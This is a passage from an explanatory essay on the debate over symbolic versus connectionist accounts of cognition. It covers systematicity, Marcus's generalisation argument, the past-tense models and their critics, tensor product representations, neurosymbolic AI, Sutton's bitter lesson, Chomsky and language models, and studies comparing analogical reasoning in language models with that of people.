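Fodor and Pylyshyn started from systematicity because it is harder to deny than the premise linguists had long used to argue for structured representations, that people can in principle understand endlessly many sentences. Connectionists could deny that anybody has an infinite capacity. A tourist with a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also prepared to bet that animals are systematic. It would be odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one where the triangle is larger.

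They also claim that people who can draw one inference can draw others of the same logical form. The evidence for this is mixed. In a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail to work out which cards would test a rule about letters and numbers, but most succeed when the rule is about the legal drinking age. Some psychologists deny that the two versions are logically the same, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that people have the general ability but fail to use it. Still, human thought seems less systematic here than in the sentences about John.

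The second premise has a gap. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation, "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" can take any noun phrase on either side, so a system that can form "John loves the girl" can also form "the girl loves John". But a programmer could write a grammar that allowed "John" only as a subject. That program would have structured symbols without being systematic, so symbols make systematicity easy to get but don't guarantee it. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that connectionists can't just stipulate that every network capable of one thought is also capable of the other, and need a mechanism that enforces it. By the same reasoning, defenders of symbols need something that enforces the right grammar.

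As for the third premise, the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised might have one unit for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", with nothing to connect them. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had never rejected structure and had made numerous attempts to build it into networks. Paul Smolensky's tensor product, the scheme for combining roles with fillers, is a good example. Suppose the vector for John is (1, 1, 0) and the vector for the role of agent, the one who does the loving, is (0, 1, 1). Multiplying each number in the first by each number in the second gives a grid:

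| | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grid represents John as the agent. Multiplying the same vector for John by a different role vector would represent him as the one who is loved. So a network can have reusable parts without needing a separate unit for each combination.

Fodor and Pylyshyn would answer that such a network only implements a symbol system. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994), which disputes their argument, calls this dilemma potentially devastating for connectionism. But much of its force comes from assuming that an implementation adds nothing to the explanation. If a network acquires reusable parts through training, it explains where the structure came from, which a theory that starts with symbols does not. An implementation should also behave exactly like the system it implements. If the vectors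 in real models fit the tensor product only approximately, the symbolic description may be the approximation, in the way that Newton's laws approximate Einstein's. The argument shows that a mind needs something that works like recombinable parts, but not that those parts must be explicit symbols or that training can't supply them.

### Marcus's network that could only copy even numbers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a narrower argument that is easier to test. In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998), he argued that the popular networks of the time could not extend a universal rule beyond the region their training examples came from. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) works through a simple case with four pairs of numbers: 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110, and 0000 with 0000. What goes with 1111?

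Given 1111, people answer 1111. They have learned "copy the input", a rule with a variable in it that applies to any content. All four examples end in 0, so they are even when read as binary numbers, while 1111 is fifteen, which is odd. Marcus trained a small network to copy even numbers. It had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a few hidden units between them. Given 1111, it generally answered 1110.

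The reason lies in how backpropagation changes a connection. In a standard network, the weight *w* from a hidden unit to an output unit changes by

Δ*w* = η × *h* × (*t* − *o*) × *s*

Here η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning, *h* is the activity of the hidden unit, *t* is the target, *o* is the actual output, and *s* is a positive number that measures how sensitive the output is at that point. Suppose activities range from 0 to 1. For the last output unit the target is 0 in every example, so *t* − *o* is never positive. Every change therefore lowers the weights into that unit or leaves them unchanged, and the unit settles near 0 whatever the input. The errors at the other three outputs don't appear in the formula. They can affect which features the hidden units learn, but the weights from those features to the last output must still be learned from that output's own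 error.

Something similar happens at the input end of the network. Training changes each connection from an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity. The last input is always 0 during training, so its connections keep their random starting values, and the network learns nothing about what a 1 there means.

Marcus stresses that the network's answer is not a mathematical error, since the probability of a final 1 in its training data was zero. The four printed examples also fit a rule that swaps the first and third digits, because those two digits always agree, but hardly anyone would propose that rule either. People prefer rules that treat all four columns alike. One inactive unit does not fully explain the failure. In another simulation, Marcus trained a network to invert all sixteen four-digit numbers, so that 1110 became 0001, and then to copy the even ones. The last units had by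 then processed both 0s and 1s, but the network still could not copy 1111.

Marcus's evidence that people do generalise this freely includes an experiment with seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to invented sentences with a pattern such as "ga na ga", then heard sentences made of new syllables. They attended longer to those that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe". He also reports a case where people behave more like the network. When experimenters secretly distorted the feedback for pointing at one or two places on a screen, people adjusted their pointing mostly near those places.

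Several changes to the design avoid the failure. One is to represent the whole number by the activity of a single unit, with one connection to a single output. Training can then only choose a multiplier, and a multiplier of 1 copies odd numbers as well as even ones, but this network can't learn arbitrary pairings, such as names and telephone numbers. Another change is to make every digit use the same weights, so that whatever the network learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. Marcus would say that a network that copies in this way implements a rule, and he notes that it has essentially the same wiring as a chip that copies.

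How well a network generalizes also depends on how it encodes its inputs. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) examines tasks that require recognizing whether two parts of the input are identical. Suppose a network learns to accept "AA" and reject "AB", and never sees the letters Y and Z. If each letter has its own unit, exchanging Y and Z in second place changes nothing in the training data, but it turns "YY" into "YZ". A learner unaffected by this exchange must give both strings the same score, so it can't tell that only "YY" has matching letters. In the paper's simulations, networks with a separate unit for each symbol failed outside the training set, while those with distributed codes, where symbols share units, partly succeeded.

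Large language models avoid much of this problem. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and the token for "1" is the same wherever it appears. Marcus also found that a network with a separate unit for each word, trained on sentences like "a rose is a rose", could not complete "a blicket is a". Current chatbots can, because they build unfamiliar words out of tokens they have produced many times before. The underlying limit remains, because every adjustment in training lowers the score of a token that never appears as the right answer, as happened with Marcus's last digit. His proof was sound for the networks it described, and developers got around the limit largely by changing the encoding and sharing weights. Researchers still disagree about whether those changes built in some of the symbol manipulation he was asking for.

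### Joining networks to symbolic tools

The modern version of the case is mostly about reliability. Its proponents argue that language models became fluent by giving up explicit symbols, and that this makes them unreliable whenever a task requires exactness. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would finish without a mistake only about 36% of the time. A program of a few lines gets every move right. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus recalls a 2025 Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models solved small towers but failed completely on larger ones. He also reports on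 a hybrid planner that used far less energy than language models, though he says the approach is no panacea.

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic programs. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), Marcus argued that the approach was "quietly winning". He goes further in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) and counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as neurosymbolic. He says its core is a deterministic loop around a language model, with an if-then conditional that has 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, and that this is exactly the direction he had been urging the field to take for 25 years. His other examples include AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and any chatbot that runs code.

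Claude Code is weak evidence for this. Almost all software contains nested conditionals, and the program that samples tokens for an ordinary chatbot is also a deterministic loop around a model. How much of the difficult work each part does would be better evidence. This is fairly clear for AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Its symbolic engine deduces whatever follows from a geometrical diagram, and a language model suggests the extra points or lines that many proofs need. On 30 olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14 and the combination solved 25. GPT-4 solved none when asked to write whole proofs by itself.

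Pairing a language model with a proof checker fits Newell and Simon's account of problem solving. They wrote that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that intelligence consists in generating the promising candidates early. Language models are good generators, and a proof checker is a perfect test of whether each step follows. Even a model that is wrong nine times out of ten is quite useful if a checker can reliably reject its wrong answers.

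However, the need for a checker can be temporary. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in a formal language that software could verify. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores from models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

A more basic objection is that a network does not become a symbol system by learning to use a calculator, just as an accountant who uses one does not have a calculator in her head. The network decides when to calculate, what to enter and whether the answer looks plausible. If those decisions are the intelligent part, the tool shows only that exact arithmetic is useful, which nobody denied. A defender of symbols can answer that the network has to write correct code before the tool can run it, and that each variable must stand for the same thing throughout.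 That is a fair point, but the evidence is then the network's own ability to write code rather than its use of the tool.

Some prominent researchers reject the hybrid programme. Scientific American reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". He bases this on what he calls the bitter lesson, that general methods which use growing computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in.

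### What would count as vindication

Marcus thinks he has already been vindicated, because companies that bet on scale ended up adding symbolic parts to their best products. Sutton would be vindicated if those parts disappeared as computing power grew, or if models learned to build whatever they needed. A model that learns through trial and error to write and run its own programs fits both views, because the interpreter that runs the programs is classical symbolic AI, but no one hand-crafted the model's decision to use it.

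A high score, with or without tools, would not satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a network could get one and still be systematic only by luck. They would want to know what in its design or training guaranteed that a network able to think that John loves the girl could also think that the girl loves John. Newell and Simon's necessity claim also depends on a network's internal structure. It would gain support if researchers found that a capable network contained parts that designate things and recombine freely, even though nobody had built them in. A generally intelligent network without such parts would refute it.

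## The case that learned networks are enough

Connectionists who think learned networks are enough start from the claim that behaviour can fit a rule even if the system producing it contains no such rule. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), compare language to a honeycomb, whose regular cells form when balls of wax press against one another. A rule can describe the pattern, but the wax doesn't contain that rule. They built a network to test whether the English past tense could work the same way.

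They chose the past tense because children's mistakes with it were among the best evidence for rules. Children begin with a few correct forms, such as "came" and "went". Later they say "comed" and "goed", and take several years to stop. They probably didn't learn "goed" from adults, so they seem to have discovered the rule "add -ed" and to be applying it too widely.

### A network for the past tense

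Rumelhart and McClelland's network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with every input connected directly to every output and no layers between them. It represented each word as overlapping triples of sounds, with the word's edges counted as sounds, so "came" became edge-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-edge. Giving every possible triple its own input unit would have required about 43,000 units, so each unit instead stood for a combination of features, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow.

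The network started with all its weights at zero. During training, the program compared each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off when it should have been on, the program added 1 to the weight from every active input. If the unit was on when it should have been off, the program subtracted 1 from those weights.

A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how this produces childlike errors. Each input pattern contains one number from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two numbers and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and a single regular pattern, and it got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it was overgeneralising, wrongly swapping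 the 7 in the exception, because 17 of the 18 patterns moved the weights towards swapping. After 500 rounds it got nearly everything right, without having stored either a rule or a list of exceptions.

The full network went through the same stages. It learned ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then 410 more, most of them regular. For about twenty rounds after the new verbs were added, the regularised forms of the common irregular verbs were together stronger than the correct forms, which then recovered. Like young children, the network also tended to leave verbs ending in "t" or "d" unchanged.

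Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training data. It produced "catched" and "digged", but also "wept" and "clung" (alongside "weeped" and "clinged"). Its answers included the correct form for 60 of the 72 regular verbs.

### Pinker and Prince's reply

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince counted only 48 successes in the same results. They required the correct form to be the network's only strong answer, whereas Rumelhart and McClelland accepted it as one of several. The network gave no strong answer for six verbs, including "jump" and "pump". It produced "membled" as well as "mailed" for "mail", and "toureder" for "tour".

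Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that children make mistakes too. In Berko's experiments, children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. But Pinker and Prince observed that children grow into adults who know that their errors are errors. They blamed the network's failures on its lack of a variable meaning "any stem". Everything the network learned was tied to particular sounds, so it could fail to produce any output for an unfamiliar combination.

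Some of their other objections were:

- The network could not represent certain words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight", but both contain exactly the same triples of sounds.
- It could easily learn rules that no human language has, such as reversing a word to turn "brag" into "garb".
- It had to learn the past tense in isolation, although the "s" in "walks" and "jogs" changes its sound for the same reason as the "ed" in "walked" and "jogged".
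- Its childlike learning curve came from the sudden jump from 10 verbs to 420. The proportion of regular verbs in the speech children hear stays roughly constant.

Pinker and Prince thought that people memorise irregular verbs and use a rule for the rest. Memory works partly by similarity, which would explain why irregular verbs cluster in families such as "cling", "sling" and "sting". The regular ending is not restricted to families of similar verbs. "Genuflected" is as good a past tense as "walked", and people will add "-ed" even to odd invented verbs like "ploamph".

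They also sketched a program that generates rules, strengthens the ones that fit more verbs and has them compete. This program would also overregularise for a while, so a child saying "comed" is weak evidence for either theory. McClelland and Patterson identify better tests in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. The rule theory predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that they apply it uniformly, and that brain damage can impair their use of it separately from their memory for irregular verbs. The network theory predicts the opposite in each case.

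Later networks solved many of the listed problems. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) trained a network that reads a verb one sound at a time and produces the past tense the same way, so it can tell "algal" from "algalgal". After training on about 3,200 verbs, it got 98.9% of unseen regular verbs right, although it turned "drawl" into "drooled". Its mistakes on irregular verbs all came from adding the regular ending, as in "throwed", and none were blends like "ated". A network trained on four verb endings together learned faster, presumably because the endings share sound patterns. The rule-learning program they used for comparison got every regular verb right and every irregular verb wrong, including the irregular verbs in its training data.

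This settles the engineering question, since a network can learn the English past tense nearly perfectly without a hand-written rule. However, Pinker and Prince had already said in a letter that they never denied this in principle, and that their concern was which theory of human psychology is true. On that question, the later evidence is much less impressive. Kirov and Cotterell compared their network with people on invented verbs such as "rife", which could become "rifed" or "rofe". Its preferences correlated with people's at 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, against 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule-based model. But when Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater repeated the comparison in *Are We There Yet?* (2019), the correlation varied with the network's random starting point, and the combined results fitted people worse than the rule-based model did.

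Prince and Pinker (1988) also warned connectionists that "you can't have it both ways". They argued that a particular network makes predictions that can turn out wrong, but a claim about networks in general explains nothing, because some network can learn almost anything. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it was unclear who had won the debate.

### Symbols as approximate descriptions

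Rumelhart and McClelland treated linguistic rules as descriptions of behaviour. Paul Smolensky, who had worked with them, developed this into a general theory in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He held that intuitive thought is caused below the level of symbols, by patterns of activity across many units, and that no single unit stands for a whole concept. In his theory, symbols and rules describe those patterns only approximately.

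One of his examples is a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit. It behaves exactly as if Ohm's law were written inside it, but only when the question is consistent and it has enough time. Otherwise, it satisfies as many of its learned constraints as it can, even if that means violating Ohm's law. A program with the law written in could compromise like this only if somebody had programmed it to.

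The obvious difficulty is how patterns of activity can keep track of who did what to whom. The earlier example of a tensor product represented John in a single role, but a sentence has several roles at once. In Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), the representation of a whole structure is

s = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where fᵢ is the vector for a filler, such as John, and rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as the one who loves. The symbol ⊗ stands for the multiplication that made the grid in the earlier example. Suppose the vectors are:

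- John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1)
- lover = (0.6, 0.8) and loved = (0.8, −0.6)

For "John loves Mary", the calculation binds John to the lover role, binds Mary to the loved role, and adds the two grids:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 |
| **Row 2** | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 |

Multiplying each row by the lover vector, entry by entry, and adding the products shows who the lover is. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is John. Using the loved vector instead gives (3, 1), which is Mary. "Mary loves John" would produce a different grid, with 2.6 and 1.8 in the first row and 2.2 and −0.4 in the second.

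Recovery is exact here because the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If their dot product were 0.6 instead of 0, the same procedure would return John plus 0.6 of Mary. A different set of multipliers could still separate the two, as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. Once there are more roles than dimensions, some confusion is unavoidable. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, says that the representation "saturates gracefully" as structures grow, so recall becomes less accurate before it fails.

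Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this does not escape the dilemma Fodor and Pylyshyn had posed. The word "John" is physically present in a written sentence and can cause things to happen, but no number or group of numbers in the grid above is the symbol for John. That symbol can be calculated from the grid, but they argued that a part that can only be calculated has no effects of its own.

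The objection is weaker than it sounds. A network can recover the representation of John with one layer of weights, and that representation can then affect any later processing. The network can also turn the grid for "John loves Mary" into the one for "Mary loves John" with a single multiplication, without extracting the representation of either person. The structure therefore affects what the network does, which seems to be what matters. Fodor and McLaughlin have a stronger point when they say that nothing forces a network to use such vectors. Smolensky designed his, and experiments are needed to find out whether training produces anything similar in a language model.

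### Hinton on prediction and understanding

By 1986, Geoffrey Hinton had shown that a network could learn its own features in a very small domain. His network learned facts about two twelve-person families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", it had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that two people were alike. But this input had to pass through a layer of only six units. After training, some of these units distinguished the English from the Italians, while others represented a person's generation or branch of the family.

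Nobody had programmed generations into the network. The feature was useful because a person's aunt is one generation above them, whichever family they come from. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts. It got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in another. These results are encouraging, but four facts are too few for a stringent test.

In 2023 Hinton shortened his estimate of how soon machines would overtake people. Since then he has described this network in lectures and interviews as a tiny ancestor of today's language models. Both the network and the models turn symbols into features, let the features interact and use the result to predict another symbol. He argues that this is what understanding consists of, and that calling it "autocomplete" misses the point, because predicting the next word really well requires understanding what came before. Ilya Sutskever,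 a former student of his who co-founded OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that ends just before the detective names the murderer, where a reader must have followed the plot to predict the name.

The argument is strongest for perfect prediction, which no model achieves. Training also rewards shallow improvements. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and a model raises the probability it gives to the murderer's name from 0.1 to 0.9. Under the error formula given earlier, its total error falls by about 2.2. Reducing the error on every token by 0.0001, perhaps through slightly better guesses about commas, would reduce the total by 10. A model can therefore become a much better predictor without following any plots.

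Hinton's supporters can answer that the easy improvements run out. Once a model has learned to predict commas and common phrases, most of its remaining errors are in places where meaning matters. This is plausible, and it fits the way larger models acquired abilities that smaller ones lacked. But it concedes that prediction doesn't guarantee understanding. Training only tends to produce it, and how much it produces has to be measured. Anyone who thinks understanding requires experience of the world will still reject Hinton's definition.

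### The bitter lesson

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is about what works in AI, and makes no claim about how people understand language. Looking back over 70 years of research, he repeatedly found that built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off and a general method using more computing power did better. In chess and Go, that method was search, later combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for finding and capturing complexity, and let the machine make the discoveries itself.

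The past-tense networks fit this pattern well. Rumelhart and McClelland designed their network's 460 sound features by hand, which caused some of the failures Pinker and Prince found. Kirov and Cotterell's network had no built-in knowledge of phonology and learned its own representation of each sound.

Some of Sutton's examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. Deep Blue judged positions partly by features its programmers had developed with grandmasters' help. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful vision networks also contain a human insight, since their designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. The transformer is a human design too. Researchers did stop supplying knowledge of the subject matter, which is a narrower lesson than Sutton's but still an important one.

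Sutton himself doubts that language models are a triumph of his principle. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the losing approach.

### Do language models refute Chomsky?

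Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with strong constraints on what a grammar can be. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A child who had mostly heard shorter sentences might equally conclude that the first "is" moves, and ask "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children do not seem to make this mistake. Chomsky explains this by proposing that they consider only rules that refer to the structure of a sentence, never rules based on word order alone.

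Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, claimed the opposite in *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023). The models produce grammatical text on almost any subject without innate constraints of the kind Chomsky describes. They also process grammar and meaning together and rely on probability throughout, whereas Chomsky separated grammar from both meaning and probability. Piantadosi regards the models as serious scientific theories of language because they are precise enough to test and no rival theory covers as much.

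Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull had published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in *The New York Times* the same month. They argued that systems like ChatGPT can learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as languages that are possible, so they can't explain why human languages take the forms they do. Pinker and Prince had made the same complaint 35 years earlier, about "brag" and "garb". The linguist Roni Katzir made a similar case in a direct reply to Piantadosi, *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023). He added that a language model has only a scale of probability, while people also have one of grammaticality and can tell when a sentence is grammatical but very unlikely, or ungrammatical but common.

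Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about impossible languages in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, and one put a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb, which requires counting in a way no known language does. The models learned ordinary English more easily. That contradicts the strong form of Chomsky's claim, though shuffled text might be harder for almost any learner. In 2025, Katzir and his colleagues repeated the experiment with more languages and alterations, and reported that GPT-2 usually learned the impossible version as easily as the real one. For now, the evidence that these models share human preferences about grammar is weak.

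A ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens. The models' success refutes the claim that no general learner could acquire grammar from text, but it doesn't show that a child could do it from a child's experience. Piantadosi acknowledged this gap and pointed to the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train models on 100 million words or fewer. Those models have done well on many tests of grammar. Even a perfect score would show only that innate grammar is unnecessary, and children might still have it.

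### Claims about machines and claims about people

Sutton's lesson is only about engineering, and would still hold if the human mind turned out to be full of innate symbols. Rumelhart and McClelland, Chomsky, Katzir and Piantadosi are arguing about people. Hinton argues about both, since he also considers language models the best available theory of how people understand language. Smolensky's theory was about human thought, but engineers can use tensor products without believing it. Language models have greatly strengthened the engineering claims. They have helped the psychological claims much less, mainly by removing the argument that only explicit rules could do the job.

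People who hold this position also use language models to explain why earlier attempts at fluid machines stayed small. Those attempts kept hand-written symbols and tried to make them more flexible. MYCIN's programmers attached degrees of confidence to its rules, and Hofstadter and Mitchell let the distances between Copycat's 60 concepts stretch and shrink. In both cases, a person still had to choose every concept in advance. In a language model, training produces the features, which are graded and sensitive to context from the start. On this view, fluidity came from replacing hand-written symbols with learned vectors, and the network itself learned any symbols that researchers later find in those vectors.

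## Whether models abstract and make analogies as people do

The best-known case for doubting that fluent networks abstract as people do comes from François Chollet, a software engineer. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure skill itself, because a developer can produce skill at almost any single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Deep Blue, for example, played superb chess but could not have learned draughts.

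Without the weights that make some tasks count for more than others, his formula is roughly:

intelligence = average, over many tasks, of difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how far a task departs from anything the system has practised, and experience means the practice it needed to reach a set level of skill. Suppose two students get the same mark in a French exam, one after three months of lessons and the other after ten years. They have equal skill, but Chollet would rate the first as the more intelligent learner. Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because Chollet defines its terms by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. The formula still implies that a test score means little unless the tester knows how much practice went into it.

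Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to control for prior knowledge and practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles takes no language and hardly any facts, only the kind of knowledge about objects, small numbers and simple spatial relations that psychologists attribute to infants.

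Melanie Mitchell, who built Copycat with Hofstadter, makes a different objection, based on the distinction between performance and competence. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, defines performance as observed behaviour, such as a test score, and competence as the general ability the test is supposed to measure. A child who has memorised the answers to a multiplication test can score well without being able to multiply, while one who can multiply may score badly because they misread the questions.

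A machine could answer one of these objections and not the other. It might learn new puzzles very quickly by using features no person would notice, which should satisfy Chollet but not Mitchell. Or it might read a trillion words and end up with exactly the concepts people have, which should satisfy only Mitchell.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Most of the argument about analogy has used Hofstadter's letter strings. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave several kinds of analogy problem to GPT-3 and to undergraduates, 57 of whom did the letter strings. Each letter-string problem gave an example of one of six changes, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter or sorting jumbled letters. Harder problems asked for the same change in a different-looking string. After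 seeing "abcd" change to "abce", for instance, the solver might have to make the equivalent change to "1234" or "iijjkkll". GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. Nobody had trained it for the task, and Webb's team concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it.

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have met such puzzles in its training data, since a number of web pages discuss them. They made up problems that were much less likely to be there, using a shuffled alphabet that begins like this:

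x y l k w b f z t n j r q a

In a reordered alphabet, "k" is the fourth letter, "b" the sixth, "r" the twelfth and "a" the fourteenth. If "xylk" changes to "xylb", what should "tnjr" change to? The last letter of "xylk" moves two places along, so the answer is "tnja". A solver who reverts to the ordinary alphabet might write "tnjt", and one who copies the new last letter would write "tnjb".

Hodel and West gave problems like this to 121 undergraduates, who did about as well as they did on the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It did comparably well to the students only when it had to remove a repeated letter or sort the letters, which are problems whose answers use only letters already in the question. Before running the study, Hodel and West showed their problems to Webb, who expected people to find them much harder too.

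They also warned against reading too much into any comparison with people. Adults would probably beat children on these problems, but nobody would conclude from that that children can't reason by analogy. The same caution applies to their own results, and they said they used the human scores only to check that the problems were reasonable.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested about 260 people and three models on letter-string problems with increasingly unfamiliar alphabets. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with an invented sequence of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's clearest advantage was their reliability on easy problems. Their scores hardly changed as the alphabets became stranger,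 while the models' scores dropped, especially with symbols. But people were not very good at the harder problems. When the string to be changed differed from the example in three ways, they got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

Lewis and Mitchell also varied another of the 2023 tests, in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of digits. In the original version, the missing digit was always at the bottom right. When they moved the gap to a random place, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on either score.

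Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests something besides analogy. The solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. The researchers gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up letter positions, and it scored about as well as the people they tested. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Of the errors made by the version with code, 46% followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

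Webb and his colleagues used Mitchell's own distinction against her, arguing that if GPT-4 understood the analogy but lost its place in the alphabet, its performance understated its competence. The defence is reasonable, and they admitted that people don't need to write a program to find the next letter. However, the version of GPT-4 with code also usually wrote out its reasoning first, whereas they told the plain version to give only the answer, so some of the improvement could have come from the reasoning. They also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, so the lack of a significant difference from people doesn't prove that the two were equal.

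Difficulty with counting is also a poor explanation for the errors when the gap is moved. If the rows are 6 6 6, 9 _ 9 and 8 8 8, filling the gap doesn't require counting through an alphabet. GPT-4 could also locate the gap in all nine cases.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, compared four later models with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. Everyone solved the same five kinds of problem in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a made-up list of symbols. The percentages of correct answers were:

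| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

On problems using the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o scored close to the adults, and no model scored far below the children. On problems using symbols, all four scored well below the children, even though the models had been given their own earlier answers to the same kinds of problem and an extra worked example.

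Stevenson and colleagues tested the counting explanation by asking the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after a given one. Llama had trouble with the symbols in this test too, as Webb and colleagues would predict. Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score fell by a third from the Latin alphabet to the symbols, so something other than miscounting must have caused the drop.

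All these models are now old. The study with the children limited each reply to ten tokens, which left models no room to reason in writing, and Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work. Donvito and Lieto (2026) wrote in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* that the literature still contained no systematic assessment of how systems as recent as GPT-5.2 handle analogy and metaphor. A reasoning model could number the letters of a shuffled alphabet before answering, so it would probably do much better than GPT-4 did, though this is a guess. The letter-string results are good evidence that the models of 2022 to 2024 were brittle when they had to answer at once, but only weak evidence about newer models.

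The tests also count only one answer as correct, a limitation unrelated to the age of the models. In Hofstadter and Mitchell's theory, the best answer to a letter-string puzzle may be one that few people think of, such as "wyz" for "xyz". Some such answers would have counted as errors in these studies, so the studies measure how often a solver agrees with most people, and only indirectly how deep its analogies are.

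### Right answers from the wrong rules

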